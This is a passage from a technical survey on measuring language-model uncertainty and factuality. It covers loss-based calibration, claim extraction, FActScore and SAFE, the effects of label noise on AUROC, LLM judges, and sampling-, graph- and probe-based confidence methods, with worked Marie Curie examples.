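Wang and Holmes base their approach on a loss, a number that measures how bad it is to give one answer when another is correct. They define the uncertainty of a request as the lowest average loss that any candidate answer achieves when compared with answers sampled from the model.

Suppose ten sampled answers about Curie's chemistry prize contain different supporting facts, but seven give the year as 1911 and three as 1912. If the loss is 0 for a matching year and 1 otherwise, answering 1911 has an average loss of 0.3 and answering 1912 has an average loss of 0.7. The uncertainty is the lower of the two, 0.3, and the supporting facts have no effect on it.

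Calibration then means that predicted losses match actual ones. Across requests with a predicted loss of 0.3, the average loss against the true answers should also be 0.3. This generalises ECE to graded losses, so evaluators don't have to label each answer right or wrong.

On five question-answering datasets, this measure generally had a lower calibration error than P(True) or verbalized confidence, with TruthfulQA as the exception. The prompts asked for single-line answers, so the result may not carry over to long ones. The measure also depends heavily on the choice of loss. Two excellent bakery names can be very different, so a loss based on ordinary similarity would give high uncertainty even if every name the model produced was suitable. To avoid this, the loss would have to treat all suitable names as equivalent.

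Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, make such choices explicit. They drop the aleatoric and epistemic labels and describe prompt, output and interpretation as one tree of possible token sequences. Someone who wants the capital of Scotland might type "capital scotland" or a full question, the model might reply in several ways, and a reader or another model then interprets the reply. Two functions define what an analysis measures:

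- A filter selects the part of the tree to study. It can fix the prompt and vary the output, for example, or vary both.
- An objective scores how far two sequences count as the same. It can require identical text, group texts by meaning, or assign a degree of similarity.

Semantic entropy keeps the prompt fixed and groups the sampled answers by meaning. Herbold and Lemmerich recommend such all-or-nothing groups for tasks with clear categories, and graded similarity for essays and summaries. Graded similarity avoids putting ten correct biographies in ten separate groups, but the similarity score may barely change when a fact in the answer changes.

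The framework's most useful addition is uncertainty about interpretation, which existing methods mostly ignore. For example, two readers may take different advice from the same paragraph. The framework does not cover verbalized confidence, and it cannot be used to determine which objective suits a user.

### Too much variety and too little

Varied bakery names are harmless, but suggesting the same name to every customer is a problem. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, treat both this sameness and confident falsehood as forms of miscalibration. They compare the distribution the model produces with the one it should match. The model should put all its probability on 1867 for Curie's birth year, but spread it across many names for a bakery.

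The argument works well when the request specifies the distribution, because we can then identify a failure without judging which answers are good. For example, a random number from 1 to 10 should be 7 about 10% of the time, but Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4o may give 7 more than 60% of the time.

Nobody has specified a distribution for bakery names. Hu and colleagues accept that the reference distribution must be estimated, but the choice of reference can determine whether a model passes. People also favour 7, so a model that copied people would fail a request for a uniformly random number. A model that copied the names of existing bakeries would repeat their clichés. Counting distinct answers may not help either, because some requests, such as for a poem, have infinitely many valid answers. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests comparing the structure or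 concepts of the answers in those cases.

Hallucination also differs from excess variety. A model that dates the chemistry prize to 1912 in every sample is wrong every time but shows no variety. Raising the temperature might produce more interesting bakery names, but it would also produce a wider range of birth years for the same person. Hu and colleagues similarly point out that a higher temperature does not teach a model which requests should get varied answers.

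They also consider the objection that these are separate problems with separate causes. They reply that their framework is diagnostic, not causal, yet they call for work on a shared root, the model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. Their examples do not establish that the problems share this root. Comparing actual with desired variety is a good way to find both problems, but a model could have perfectly calibrated confidence in every date and still offer everyone the same bakery name.

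### What "correct" means without a fact check

Advice, essays and plans usually contain some checkable facts, and fact-checking can label those. The rest needs another standard. Take a request for a three-day trip to Kraków that costs less than €300:

| What the confidence is about | What settles it |
|---|---|
| The museum is open on Monday | A fact check |
| The plan stays within the budget and no visits overlap | Arithmetic and a timetable |
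| The trip will go as planned | What happens on the trip |
| The plan suits this traveller | The judgement of the traveller or of reviewers |

Outcomes seem the most objective standard for a whole travel plan, but a single outcome is weak evidence of a plan's quality, because bad weather or good luck can also decide whether the trip succeeds. Checking whether plans with a confidence of 0.8 succeed about 80% of the time requires many comparable trips on which people follow the plans.

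Graders can give an essay a grade instead of marking it correct or incorrect. Loss-based calibration fits this case because it can compare the grade a model expects with the grade its essay receives. The grade still depends on what the graders value, such as originality or a clear argument.

When reviewers judge an answer, confidence can mean the probability that a randomly chosen reviewer would approve of it. If six out of ten reviewers approve of a piece of advice, 0.6 is the right confidence, even for a model that knows everything relevant, because the remaining doubt reflects disagreement among people. Baan and colleagues give the example "Should we have guns at home?", which people answer differently depending on where and how they live. A majority vote would label advice with a six-to-four split "correct" and make 0.6 look underconfident. The right confidence also depends on who the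 reviewers are, since 60% of one group might approve of the same advice as 90% of another.

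## Dividing an answer into parts and checking each one

Suppose the target is factual correctness, so each part of an answer needs its own confidence and its own verdict of true or false. A unit is the piece of text that gets both. There are several candidates:

| Unit | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token | "12" in "1912" | It has a probability but is neither true nor false by itself |
| Phrase | "in 1912" | Its truth depends on the rest of the sentence |
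| Claim | "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" | Someone has to rewrite the text to obtain it |
| Sentence | "She shared the physics prize in 1903 and won the chemistry prize in 1912." | It can be partly right |
| Line | One line of a program or calculation | It can be correct in itself but rely on a mistake higher up |

The practical units for dividing prose are usually sentences or claims. Simple software can find where sentences end, but dividing them into claims normally takes a language model.

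### Turning a sentence into claims

Take the sentence "She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, won the chemistry prize in 1912 and remains the most inspiring scientist of her time." The extractor replaces "she" and "her husband" with names, completes "the chemistry prize", and writes one statement for each piece of information:

- Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie. (True)
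- Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband. (True)
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. (False)
- Marie Curie was the most inspiring scientist of her time. (An opinion, so it gets no verdict)

If a sentence makes three checkable claims and one is wrong, the sentence as a whole is wrong, even though two of its claims are right. Results can therefore differ a great deal depending on whether claims or sentences are checked. Bouchard and colleagues found that 72.3% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct, but only 46.2% of the sentences. Part of the gap may be because they left opinions out of the claims but kept every sentence.

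Errors also tend to occur together. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's biographies averaged 4.4 facts per sentence and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Since 58% of the facts were supported, nearly 90% of the sentences would have been mixed if errors were scattered at random. A likely reason is that the share of supported facts fell from 80% for well-known people to 16% for obscure ones. A thousand claims from thirty biographies are therefore weaker evidence of a model's accuracy than a thousand unrelated claims.

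Claims are easier to grade than sentences. Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade samples that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded, and the two models agreed on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. Two of the researchers also checked 410 claims that Gemini had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, 13 couldn't be understood without the surrounding text, and Gemini had missed three claims.

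### When the extractor changes

Those are good results for one extractor, but another may divide the same text differently. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran six extractors on the same set of texts, biographies of 500 people by each of 12 models. Depending on the extractor, the average number of claims supported by the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 per biography. The share of claims that Wikipedia supported also varied with the extractor.

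Splitting claims more finely can raise the score of the ten-claim Curie biography, which has eight claims right. An extractor might split the claim about the 1912 prize into "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry", which is true, and "Curie won it in 1912", which is false. It might also split the claim about Paris into "Curie died", which is true, and "Curie died in Paris", which is false. Ten of twelve claims would then be right, and the score would rise from 80% to 83%.

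Wanner and colleagues prefer an extractor prompted with examples that they split by hand into single properties and relations. It found the most claims but gave the biographies a lower factual score than most other extractors did, so a high score isn't evidence of good extraction. The examples in a prompt seemed to matter more than the instruction, since two prompts with the same examples but different instructions produced identical claims for one test sentence.

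Their measure of quality is the number of claims that the original sentence supports. An extractor could raise that number by writing every claim twice, so it needs the kind of manual inspection that they did for two sentences. They and Bouchard and colleagues found several kinds of fault:

- A claim can lose its context. Nobody can check "She won it again" without knowing who won what.
- Claims can overlap. For a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, some extractors kept repeating earlier information and adding a detail. One false detail can then make several claims false.
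- Claims can be trivial or nonsensical. A grammar-based extractor turned a mention of "civil rights" into "Rights are civil", and a sentence about Nash's degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree".
- Claims can be missing. None of the six extractors produced the simple claim that Alfred Hitchcock had died, because they always attached the date or the place.

Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding claims that the original sentence does not support. This removed 1.2 of 43.5 claims per biography for their own extractor, and about four for the grammar-based one. To detect omissions, *DecMetrics* (2025) recombines the claims and uses an entailment model to estimate whether they cover the original. Neither check would remove duplicate or trivial claims.

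Claims can also be true separately but misleading together. "Pierre Curie handled radium for years and died in 1906" contains two true claims, but it suggests that radiation killed him, when a horse-drawn wagon ran him over. Omissions can mislead too. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that tells how she lost her place in the line of succession but not how she regained it and became queen. To catch such cases, a checker has to judge the whole passage as well as each claim.

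### FActScore and SAFE

The FActScore procedure of 2023 is the model for many later ones:

1. Ask a language model for a biography of each of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages, and leave out refusals.
2. Have InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into short facts, and have human annotators correct the result.
3. Have other annotators mark each fact as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.
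4. Divide the number of supported facts by the number of all facts, and average over the biographies.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based service Perplexity 71.5%. Irrelevant facts count against the model, but refusals and omissions do not. The procedure assumes that nobody would dispute whether Wikipedia supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that Wikipedia contains no contradictions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, lists the same three assumptions.

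Two annotators labelled the same facts for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity. Min and colleagues then examined 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts. Three of the labels were annotation errors, five facts were subjective, one was irrelevant, and in one case Wikipedia was inconsistent and wrong. Another seven facts were labelled unsupported because Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have included if it were true, such as a film role. Such an omission is reasonable evidence that someone did not appear in a famous film, but weaker evidence that they did not donate to charity.

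Human labels cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. For each fact, it retrieves passages from Wikipedia and prompts a language model to judge whether the fact is true. A stricter version also requires a second model, which draws on Wikipedia text, to assign a high probability to the fact's wording. The best version for each of the three models gave a score within two percentage points of the human score.

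That accuracy applies to the average, not to each label. If a checker marks ten true claims as false and ten false claims as true, the score doesn't change, but twenty labels are wrong. ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller Llama-based checker did, but its overall scores were often less accurate because most of its errors were unsupported facts that it accepted. Accurate labels matter more than an accurate average for testing confidence in individual claims.

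In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a set of requests for long factual answers, and SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE splits an answer into individual facts and checks them using GPT-3.5 and Google Search. Google Search covers more topics than Wikipedia and includes recent events, but the same claim could get a different label when the search results change.

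LongFact also gives credit for including enough facts. Its score, F1@K, combines two quantities, where K is the number of facts that a reader would want:

precision = supported facts ÷ (supported + unsupported facts)

recall = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the Curie biography with eight supported facts out of ten and K = 20, precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4 and F1@20 is 0.53. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and a weaker 0.82 for unsupported ones. Correlated counts do not establish that the two checkers label the same claims as unsupported.

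### Agreement with human checkers

Bouchard and colleagues measured agreement between two AI graders, both of which compared claims with a Wikipedia article. Two graders can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares AI judges' labels with a human's, though on short questions. Three small models each answered 300 questions, and a human annotator labelled the 900 answers. The annotator could look beyond the reference answer when it did not settle a factual detail. Seven AI judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. One version, the "reference wording", instructed the judge to reject anything the reference did not support. Another, the "factual wording", instructed it to reject only contradictions and false details.

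The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Each figure is an average over the three sets of answers.

| Judge | Kappa, reference wording | Kappa, factual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.19 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.41 | 0.72 |
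| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on a subset of 300 answers, and the best judges came fairly close to that level of agreement. But a strong model judged very poorly when given the wrong instruction. Of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the annotator accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 with the reference wording and 40 with the factual wording.

The judge rejected correct answers mostly because they included extra information. If the reference is "Warsaw" and the answer adds the correct year of birth, the addition is true but has no support in the reference. Removing such additions lowered the judge's rejection rate for correct answers from 52.9% to 23.2%.

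Valjakka and colleagues point out that dividing a text into claims doesn't solve this. A checker that compares claims with one Wikipedia article can make the same mistake with any true fact the article omits. Once the judge had the right criterion, longer instructions did not consistently help either.

### Random label errors

Some label errors are unrelated to the confidence score being tested. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive how these errors affect AUROC. Suppose half of the claims are true, a score has an AUROC of 0.80, and a checker flips 10% of the labels at random. The labels are then correct for 90% of the claims labelled true and 90% of those labelled false.

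AUROC compares a claim labelled true with one labelled false. There are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The score ranks the pair correctly 80% of the time.
- Both labels are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The pair is the wrong way round, so the ranking agrees with the labels only 20% of the time.
- One label is wrong, with probability 0.18. Both claims are really true or both really false, so the ranking agrees with the labels half the time.

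The measured AUROC is 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.74.

Labelling errors distort AUROC more when one class is rare. If 90% of claims are true and the checker again flips 10% of the labels, half of the claims labelled false are actually true, and the measured AUROC falls from 0.80 to about 0.65. This problem grows as models improve, because false claims become rarer and mislabelled true claims make up more of the "false" group.

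Given enough data, random errors in checking claims still leave methods in the right order. With balanced classes and a 10% error rate, a method with a true AUROC of 0.75 would measure 0.70, still below a method that measures 0.74. But random errors can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. At the same error rate, claims that deserve a confidence of 0.95 would appear correct only 86% of the time.

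### Errors that labels and scores share

The ranking of the methods can also change if errors in the labels are related to errors in the confidence scores. Suppose a checker labels four answers and wrongly rejects the long correct one. Score A is higher for correct answers, while score B is higher for short answers, whatever their content.

| Answer | True verdict | Checker's verdict | Score A | Score B |
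|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Correct | Correct | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Long | Correct | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Short | Wrong | Wrong | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Long | Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 | 0.4 |

With the true verdicts, A has a perfect AUROC of 1 and B has 0.5, which is no better than chance. With the checker's verdicts, A drops to 0.67 and B rises to 0.83. B then scores higher than A because both B and the checker are biased against long answers.

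Many studies have used a checker with this bias, ROUGE-L, which compares an answer with a reference by the longest sequence of words they share. If the reference is "Warsaw", the answer "She was born in Warsaw" gets 0.33 on the usual version of ROUGE-L. Researchers have used a cut-off of 0.3, which makes this answer correct, and a cut-off of 0.5, which makes it wrong. "Marie Curie was born in the city of Warsaw" gets 0.20 and fails under either cut-off.

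Santilli and colleagues tested how much this affects comparisons of uncertainty methods. They applied eight methods to answers from four models of about 7 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, and labelled the answers with seven checkers. The models had to answer in one brief sentence. Four people also judged each of 450 answers from three of the datasets.

The ranking of the uncertainty methods depended on the checker. Answer length alone did well as an uncertainty score when the checker measured word overlap or the similarity of text vectors, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language-model judges agreed most closely with people. Sequence probability, which falls with every extra token, was among the methods whose rank changed most.

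Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, found large changes on similar data. They replaced ROUGE labels with verdicts from GPT-4o-mini on answers from a Llama and a Mistral model. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google:

| Uncertainty method | ROUGE labels | GPT-4o-mini labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank (from internal states) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
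| EigenScore (from internal states) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Semantic entropy rose from fourth place to first. The paper reports a 45.9% drop in perplexity's AUROC, but it calculates that percentage relative to the new, lower value. Relative to the original value, the drop is 31%. This was also the most extreme case. For Llama, the average AUROCs of perplexity and semantic entropy rose slightly with the new labels.

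Three people checked 200 of the Mistral answers, a sample chosen to include many on which ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini disagreed. When GPT-4o-mini marked an answer as wrong, people agreed 74% of the time, compared with 40% for ROUGE. Because the sample was difficult, these percentages probably understate how well both checkers do on ordinary answers. In another test, repeating the sentences in the answers raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964 with ROUGE labels, although the repetitions added no information.

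Length is a source of bias, but it also helps predict errors, because wrong answers did tend to be longer. Even with GPT-4o-mini labels, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to 0.732 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues got a much worse result for length, perhaps because they required single-sentence answers. So a correlation with length isn't enough to dismiss an uncertainty method, but every comparison should include length as a baseline.

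A language model used as a judge can share errors with the model it checks. If both wrongly date Curie's chemistry prize to 1912, the judge will accept the claim, and a model that states the date confidently will look accurate. Santilli and colleagues warn especially against using the same model to produce both the confidence and the verdict. Giving the judge a source should help if the source covers the claim.

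### Human checking and computed answers

Human checkers could replace automatic judges. They don't share a model's token probabilities, and they can look for evidence outside the reference, but they are expensive. At $4 per biography, Min and colleagues would have paid $26,000 to have people check the 6,500 biographies that they scored automatically. For biographies with 26 to 41 facts, that is about 10 to 15 cents per fact, not including the cost of labeling the same facts twice. Checkers for specialist subjects would cost more.

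People also make mistakes, and they can repeat a model's errors if they see its reasoning before they decide. For *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people re-examined benchmark labels that conflicted with the verdicts of two language models. They worked separately, but both saw the models' reasons and the passages the models had marked. Neither had experience in the datasets' subject areas. If they could not agree, a majority vote among the original label, the two human labels and the two model verdicts decided the result. This procedure finds suspicious labels with little effort, but it is not an independent human check, because a persuasive model explanation could influence both people. It would be safer to have them label the claim before seeing any model output.

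Another way to avoid judges is to use tasks with computable answers. For example, a program can calculate every entry of a matrix and compare each one with the model's answer, producing thousands of labels with little effort. Each entry is already a separate unit, so there is no need for an extractor, which might lose context or write the same claim twice. But these tasks are less realistic than open-ended writing, because the model doesn't choose what to include or how to word it. A method that finds wrong matrix entries would still need to be tested on prose with human labels before anyone relied on it to find the wrong date in a biography.

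## Estimating confidence in each part

After dividing the Curie biography into claims, a program has to give each claim a confidence. The claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912" is false, because she won it in 1911, so a useful method should give it a lower confidence than the true claims around it. Most methods try to do this without looking anything up. They use other sampled answers, new questions put to the model, token probabilities, the model's own estimate or the numbers inside the network.

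### Agreement with other samples

The simplest approach is to ask for the biography again several times. If the model has no firm knowledge of the date, the new biographies should disagree about it. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, applies this idea to each sentence of an answer by checking whether other samples support it. LUQ, the method of Zhang and colleagues, builds on SelfCheckGPT, and one version of it scores claims instead of sentences. For a claim, the procedure is:

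1. Sample m more answers to the same request.
2. Use an entailment model to estimate, for each sample, the probability that the sample implies the claim.
3. Average these probabilities:

confidence in claim = (1 ÷ m) × sum over samples of P(sample implies claim)

An entailment model also gives probabilities that the sample contradicts the claim or is neutral towards it. Suppose five samples give these invented figures for the 1912 claim:

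| Sample | Implies | Contradicts | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample that gives 1912 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Three samples that give 1911 (each) | 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| One sample that mentions the prize but not the year | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Averaging the "implies" column, as in the formula, gives a confidence of 0.21. SelfCheckGPT and LUQ leave out the neutral probability and average "implies" ÷ ("implies" + "contradicts"), which gives 0.31. Averaging 1 − "contradicts" gives 0.43, because the sample without a year then counts as support for the claim.

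Plain entailment penalises omissions, so a true detail that only one sample mentions gets low confidence. Still, Bouchard and colleagues found that plain entailment ranked claims better than the other two scores for every model and dataset they tried. A likely reason is that models tend to repeat well-learned facts across samples and vary the details they invent.

Zhang and colleagues tested uncertainty scores on whole biographies written by six models. LUQ's correlation with the share of supported facts ranged from −0.60 for GPT-4 to −0.85 for Gemini 1.0 Pro. SelfCheckGPT did almost as well, at −0.53 and −0.85 for the same two models. The methods mainly differ in that SelfCheckGPT compares one answer with the samples, while LUQ compares each sampled answer with the others and averages the results. GPT-4 was the most accurate model and declined 13% of the requests, so its remaining biographies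 probably varied too little in quality for any score to predict the differences well.

### Linking claims and samples in a graph

Counting the samples that support a claim treats all samples as equally trustworthy. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Mingjian Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) also takes into account the other claims in each sample. Its method extracts the claims from every sample, merges duplicates, and builds a graph that links each claim to every sample that implies it. The confidence assigned to a claim then depends on the claim's position in the graph.

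The score that did best in their tests is closeness centrality. The distance between two points is the number of lines on the shortest path between them, and

closeness = smallest possible total distance to all other points ÷ actual total distance

A claim that every sample implies is one line from each sample and two from each other claim, so its closeness is 1. Here is an example with four samples, A to D:

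| Claim about Curie | Samples that imply it | Share of samples | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was born in Warsaw | A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discovered polonium | A, B, C | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Studied at the Sorbonne | A | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Won the chemistry prize in 1912 | D | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The last two claims have one supporting sample each. The Sorbonne claim has higher closeness because sample A shares more claims with the other samples than sample D does. Closeness works if errors cluster in bad samples, but it helps less when a mostly correct biography contains one wrong date.

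In the original experiments, closeness clearly beat the alternatives on biographies and on long answers about entities from PopQA, a question-answering dataset. Later comparisons found that closeness had little benefit over counting supporting samples. On biographies, Fan and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.841 for closeness and 0.833 for the count. On LongFact, the averages were 0.714 for closeness and 0.723 for the count.

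### Asking about the claim separately

A separate question about a claim removes the influence of the rest of the biography. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, adapted semantic entropy to long answers in this way. They considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it, but a new sentence might describe a person's family where the old one described a profession. Their method works as follows:

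1. Divide the biography into factual claims.
2. Have a language model write questions that each claim could answer.
3. Have the original model answer each question three times.
4. Group the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, and calculate the entropy over the groups.
5. Average the entropies over the questions for that claim.

They tested it on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but no extensive biographies online, and labelled 150 claims by hand. The method had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true and a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. With only 150 claims, the experiment is better evidence that the method can work than of how well it works in general.

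Entropy also ignores which group contains the claim:

| Three new answers to the question about the 1912 claim | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 1912, 1912, 1912 | 0 |
| 1911, 1912, 1912 | 0.56 |
| 1911, 1911, 1912 | 0.69 |
| 1911, 1911, 1911 | 0.56 |

In the last row, every new answer contradicts the claim, but the entropy is lower than in the row above, where one new answer agrees with it. Comparing the new answers directly with the claim would avoid this.

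IUQ (Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification), the method of Fan and colleagues, makes that comparison. It samples five long answers, asks up to three questions about each claim and gets three answers to each question. The model then estimates how far those answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. IUQ also carries some of this contradiction forward to later claims, in amounts that shrink exponentially with distance, because the model may have written those claims to fit an earlier mistake. It then combines the result with the share of samples that support the claim. The paper's formula multiplies the two, which would give zero uncertainty to a claim that no sample supports, so the experiments probably used a slightly different formula.

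Averaged over six models, IUQ's AUROC was 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on LongFact, about 0.02 to 0.03 above the simple count of supporting samples. Carrying contradictions forward contributed less than 0.01 in a test on four of the models. For GPT-4o alone, IUQ did no better than closeness on biographies. IUQ also takes a lot of computation. For 485 long answers, GPT-4o gave 61,161 short answers to 20,387 questions, or about 126 short answers for each long one.

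### Token probabilities within a claim

Another option is to use the probabilities the model already computed for the tokens that express the claim. Averaging them brings back the wording problem, since a low probability for "won" may mean only that the model could have written "received".

Claim-conditioned probability, which Fadeeva and colleagues introduced in 2024, removes much of this effect. At each position, it takes the most probable alternatives to the chosen token and uses an entailment model to compare their meanings. Alternatives that change the subject drop out, and the score for that position is

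probability of alternatives with the same meaning ÷ probability of alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning

Here "alternatives with the same meaning" includes the chosen token itself. Suppose a model wrote "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912", and that for the last word it gave "1912" a probability of 0.45, "1911" 0.30, "Stockholm" 0.15 and "December" 0.10, treating each year as one token. "1911" contradicts the claim. "Stockholm" and "December" would have begun a different kind of statement, so the score excludes them. The score for the year is 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. If the only alternatives to "won" were "received" and "was awarded", its score would be 1, so the choice of verb would not affect the result. Multiplying the scores over the claim gives a confidence of 0.60.

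The reasoning behind claim-conditioned probability is sound, but the method performed poorly in Fan and colleagues' comparison. Averaged over five open models, its AUROC was 0.651 on biographies and 0.533, barely above chance, on LongFact. The ordinary per-token average scored 0.620 and 0.552. One possible reason is that once a biography has called someone a painter, the name of an art school becomes probable whether or not the person went there.

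### Asking the model for a number

A program can also show the model each claim and ask how likely it is to be true, or compute P(True) for it. This needs no extra biographies, and the model judges each claim separately from the rest of the answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to attach a confidence to each claim as it reasons.

In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, the stated confidences of untrained models ranked claims only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.69 on biographies, depending on the model, and 0.58 to 0.65 on science and geography. A model that has learned the wrong year may state high confidence in it for the same reason it wrote that year.

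### Probes on hidden states

At each token, a language model computes lists of numbers called hidden states, which it uses to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details while the model writes.

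Their simplest probe reads the hidden state at one layer near the end of the network. It multiplies each number in that state by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total to a probability. An entity such as "1912" gets the highest probability given to any of its tokens. This suits dates, because the mistake in "born in 2002" may be only in the last two digits. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights.

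To get training labels, Obeso and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | LongFact | HealthBench (medical answers) | TriviaQA (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token average probability | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Simple probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
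| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The medical result is the most encouraging, because the training data did not include HealthBench. But the comparison leaves out simply checking whether sampled answers agree with a claim, which has done better than semantic entropy elsewhere. So the comparison doesn't show that probes beat the best sampling methods.

An AUROC of 0.90 still allows many mistakes. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of real entities, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones on LongFact. In a text with 80 real entities and 20 invented ones, it would flag about 14 invented entities and 8 real ones.

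The labels also contain errors. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The procedure also labels entities as invented when the search finds too little information, so it could mislabel real but obscure people.

Entity probes have trouble detecting false relationships between real things. "Marie Curie shared the chemistry prize with Pierre Curie" is false, but both people and the prize are real. The labelling procedure sometimes marks a whole phrase in such cases, so the probes can catch some of these errors.

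A probe's performance also depends on the kind of text it was trained on. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests on single-sentence answers, a classifier that used the final hidden state had an average AUROC of 0.687, compared with 0.790 for semantic entropy, and it did even worse when the training and test questions came from different datasets. A probe that works well on one kind of text therefore needs to be tested again on another.

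### Five models compared

Bouchard and colleagues ran most of the sampling methods, along with stated confidence, on the same answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick. The prompts asked for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The models gave one original answer and ten samples for each prompt. For the question-based scores, they answered one question per claim six times.

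The table shows the range over the five models. The question-based row uses non-contradiction between answers, which was usually the best version.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | ECE, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entailment | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Closeness in the graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.09–0.21 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 | 0.09–0.23 |
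| Question-based | 0.62–0.65 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.17–0.29 |

The best AUROC for each combination of model and dataset ranged from 0.67 to 0.80. Plain entailment was best in three of the ten combinations and within 0.01 of the best in the other seven, so building a graph barely improved the results. Scoring whole sentences worked less well, with an AUROC of at most 0.716.

Few of the scores were well calibrated. ECE was rarely below 0.1, and for some graph scores it was above 0.6. PageRank, for example, divides a total of 1 among all the claims and samples in the graph, so even a claim that every sample supports gets a tiny score. It still ranked claims reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.77 on biographies. Turning such a score into a probability requires labelled examples.

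The weak question-based results have at least two explanations. One is that small claims often make bad questions. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor":

- "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, because she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer.
- "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers.
- "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has one correct answer but gives it away.

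The model may also answer "Which element did Marie Curie discover?" with polonium one time and radium the next. Both answers are right, but their disagreement lowers the estimated confidence. The full sentence about Ryan leads to a better question, "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", because the complete list is the one correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, which may partly explain their better results.

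The other explanation is that this version compares the new answers only with one another. If all six new answers give 1911, they agree perfectly, so the 1912 claim gets high confidence. Bakman and colleagues checked the new answer against the claim, which worked best of the three approaches they tried. The result is therefore weak evidence against asking separate questions in general.

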